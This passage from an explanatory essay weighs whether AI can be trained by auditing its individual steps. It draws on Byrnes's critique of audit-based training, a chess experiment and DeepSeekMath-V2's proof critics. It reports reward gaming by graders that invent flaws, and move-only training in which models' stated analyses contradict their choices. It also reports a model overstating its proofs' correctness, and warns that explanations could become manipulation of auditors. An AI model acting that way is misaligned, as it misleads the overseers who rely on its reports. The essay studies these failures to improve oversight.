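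One reason is that the auditor lacks context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature its steel was tempered. An auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't tell whether this matters. Because the AI's only goal is to do well in the audit, the auditor would have to pick out this proposal from thousands or millions of similar ones, not just judge it acceptable. Byrnes thinks that would mean redoing much of the project. He expects particular trouble with steps meant to find something out, since their value is hard to explain to an outsider.

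The other reason is that an AI may be right on grounds people can't follow. Byrnes's example is move 37 in a game played by the Go program AlphaGo. The move was effective, although human experts would have scolded a pupil for playing in that style. An AI trained on audits can't act on an understanding of the world that its supervisors lack. Byrnes adds that we may want this restriction, but that it still reduces performance.

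This drawback is known as an alignment tax. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky expects a smaller tax, and so do Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, who want to build AI systems out of tasks that people can understand. Lightman and colleagues reported a "negative alignment tax", because their process-supervised grader picked right answers more often than one trained only on outcomes.

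That result doesn't refute Byrnes, who accepts that the tax may be zero or negative for current systems and expects it to grow as AI becomes better at working things out. Lightman and colleagues also used their grader's scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and people could check the steps.

### Testing the premises

#### Whether someone has to endorse every step

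With labels from sampled continuations, training can reward a step that no person has understood or approved. *Math-Shepherd* reports that reinforcement learning with rewards based on such labels raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent when the reward came only from a grader of whole solutions.

This moves the limit but doesn't remove it, because the completer has to be good enough to make use of the step, and someone has to know the right answer. If a brilliant first move wins only with perfect play afterwards, a weak completer will lose from it and give it a low score. The aeroplane example has no answer key, and carrying out the proposals to see what happens would defeat the purpose of Karnofsky's scheme.

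A grader that checks only validity can approve a step much more easily, because it doesn't need to know whether the step will help. But since it accepts every valid step, the model can't learn from its scores which valid step to choose. Developers can combine these scores with a reward for the final result, and the model can then learn to make choices that the grader doesn't understand. This works only if the final result can be checked.

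#### Grounds that are not on the page

A grader can check a deep search if the model writes it out. A program can re-run every step of a long multiplication or check every line of a strategy for a mate in three. The grader may need a computer to get through a long chain, but no step requires more insight than the grader has.

A step such as "this knight move wins" is hard to grade when the grounds for it aren't in the model's written reasoning. If they are in a draft that the grader hasn't seen, the developer can supply the draft. If they are in the trained weights, the grader could re-run the whole network, which is also a long chain of small computations. But this would confirm only that the network ranks the move above the others, not that the move wins.

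#### Short reasons that nobody has found

A model's failure to give a short reason doesn't show that none exists. In Nim, a count of binary digits can justify a move that an AI found by deep search. Nobody has shown that AlphaGo's move 37 lacks a short reason of this kind.

The premise needs only the weaker claim that the model can't produce a short reason when the grader needs one. This is often true, but training can change it. Rewarding only justified steps encourages the model to look for justifications, some of which may be good ones that people didn't know.

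The same incentive can produce bad explanations. Byrnes expects the explanations to become gradually more elaborate, and to turn into manipulation or even disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. Rewarding explanations therefore helps only to the extent that the grader can detect false ones.

#### Graders that do more than read

The argument assumes a grader who only reads a step and scores it, but a grader can also ask questions, call in a second model as a critic, or play out a line of moves. Byrnes accepts that thorough AI-assisted audits would reduce the problem but doubts they would eliminate it. The debate theorems support both points. A critic can make up for a weak judge when the model can write out its full argument or when the argument still holds despite a few errors, but there is no such guarantee for most deep forced wins.

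Playing out a sequence of moves on a chessboard is harmless. But in Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor may not score the proposed email to the bolt supplier by sending it and seeing whether the reply is useful, because the AI would then be learning from real consequences. The auditor could use a simulation instead, if someone could build an accurate enough one.

The conclusion therefore holds for fewer steps than the argument suggests. It applies only when the model can't write down the grounds for a step, the grader can't test the step in some other way, and nobody can check the result or safely use it as a reward. Nobody has measured how often useful work depends on such steps. Byrnes worries that his objections to process-based supervision may have good answers, and he bases them on a particular view of how future AI will work.

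### Chess analysis checked by an engine

Chess is a good test because reasoning about a move mixes claims that anyone can check with claims that depend on a deep search. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find the best move in a position and explain it. They first fine-tuned the models on 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format, which lets a simple program extract every claim. Each analysis compares three candidate moves. For each move, it records whether the move captures a piece or gives check, along with estimates of the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning, and a prediction of how play would continue.

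The researchers then used reinforcement learning on positions from 50,000 puzzles. A separate network, trained to predict the chance of winning after any move, supplied the reward for the model's chosen move. One version of the training used only this reward and one for correct formatting. In the other, the program also scored the analysis. It verified captures and checks against the position, and compared estimates and continuations with the output of the chess engine Stockfish. A stated winning chance earned full marks if it was within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and nothing if it was more than 10 points away. The program also tested whether the model chose the move it had given the highest chance of winning.

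These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B on new positions:

| Measure | After fine-tuning only | Reward for the move | Reward for the move and the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in the stated winning chances | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Captures described correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Predicted moves that match Stockfish's | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
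| Chosen move has the highest stated winning chance | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

With a reward for the move alone, the model played much better, but its explanations got worse. The effect was stronger in a second model, based on Llama, which chose the move it had rated highest only 31 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent. The error figures count a missing estimate as 100 points, so part of the increase in error comes from omissions. Even so, a model that finds the best move more than half the time while contradicting its own analysis two times out of three can't be getting its moves from that analysis. This supports the premise that some correct steps depend on judgement in the trained weights.

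Scoring the analysis didn't make the models play worse, but this doesn't refute the ceiling argument, because the grader was a far stronger player than the model. A person with no engine could confirm that a move captures a pawn, but not that it gives a winning chance of 87 per cent. Stockfish had searched each training position to a depth of 25 half-moves before grading began, so the scores for promise came from redoing the search. A local grader could have scored only captures, checks and consistency. If a model played better than every available engine, the method would have no reliable source for the scores for promise. The models were also still rewarded separately for the move, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when step scores are the only reward.

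The predicted continuations were the hardest part to learn. Kim and colleagues automatically gave more weight to whatever the model did worst, and continuations ended up with the largest weight of any claim. The training reward for continuations still stayed below 0.05 out of 1. Even with an engine grading every attempt, the model learned to choose good moves much more easily than to write down the continuations that justify them.

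### A critic for proofs and a critic for the critic

A written proof is different because it is supposed to give the grounds for its conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without a formal checker or reference solutions. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.

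They then trained a critic to list a proof's flaws and give it a score, rewarding it for coming close to the mathematicians' score. Because the reward depended only on the score, a critic could invent an error in line 5 of a proof that actually fails because of line 12, give the proof 0 and still get the full reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in graders that compare a model's responses. When researchers trained such a grader only on its verdicts, the verdicts improved, but its stated reasons agreed less with those that people gave.

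To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a second critic that reads the problem, the proof and the first critique, then judges whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on critiques rated by mathematicians. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's rating, so inventing a flaw lowered the reward. The average rating of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second critic also produced these ratings, so some of the gain may reflect its biases rather than better critiques.

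*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes this as a debate-like form of training. It resembles debate in structure because a flaw is hard to find but much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The debate theorems don't apply directly, because both critics are rewarded for agreeing with experts rather than for defeating each other.

The critic then graded the model that wrote the proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how accurate and well justified the assessment was. Without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the critic easily found errors. For the hardest problems, the researchers started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. The model then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. The mathematicians judged that the system solved five of the six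 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

These proofs contain ideas that most people could not have found, but an expert with enough time could check every line. A step can depend on an inspired guess about which quantity to consider, and the grader doesn't need to know where the guess came from. The ceiling argument therefore doesn't apply to proofs that are written out in full. The critics save expert labour, which becomes scarce as proofs get longer and their errors subtler.

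The grading signal originally came from the mathematicians' scores, but in the last two rounds of training the critics labelled all the new proofs themselves. Several critiques examined each proof, and the second critic voted on every alleged flaw. If it upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it upheld no alleged flaw, the proof got 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but give no figures. A person can look up the specific flaw behind a low label, but a label of 1 means only that the critics confirmed no flaw. If they all miss the same kind of error, the next round of training rewards proofs that contain it.
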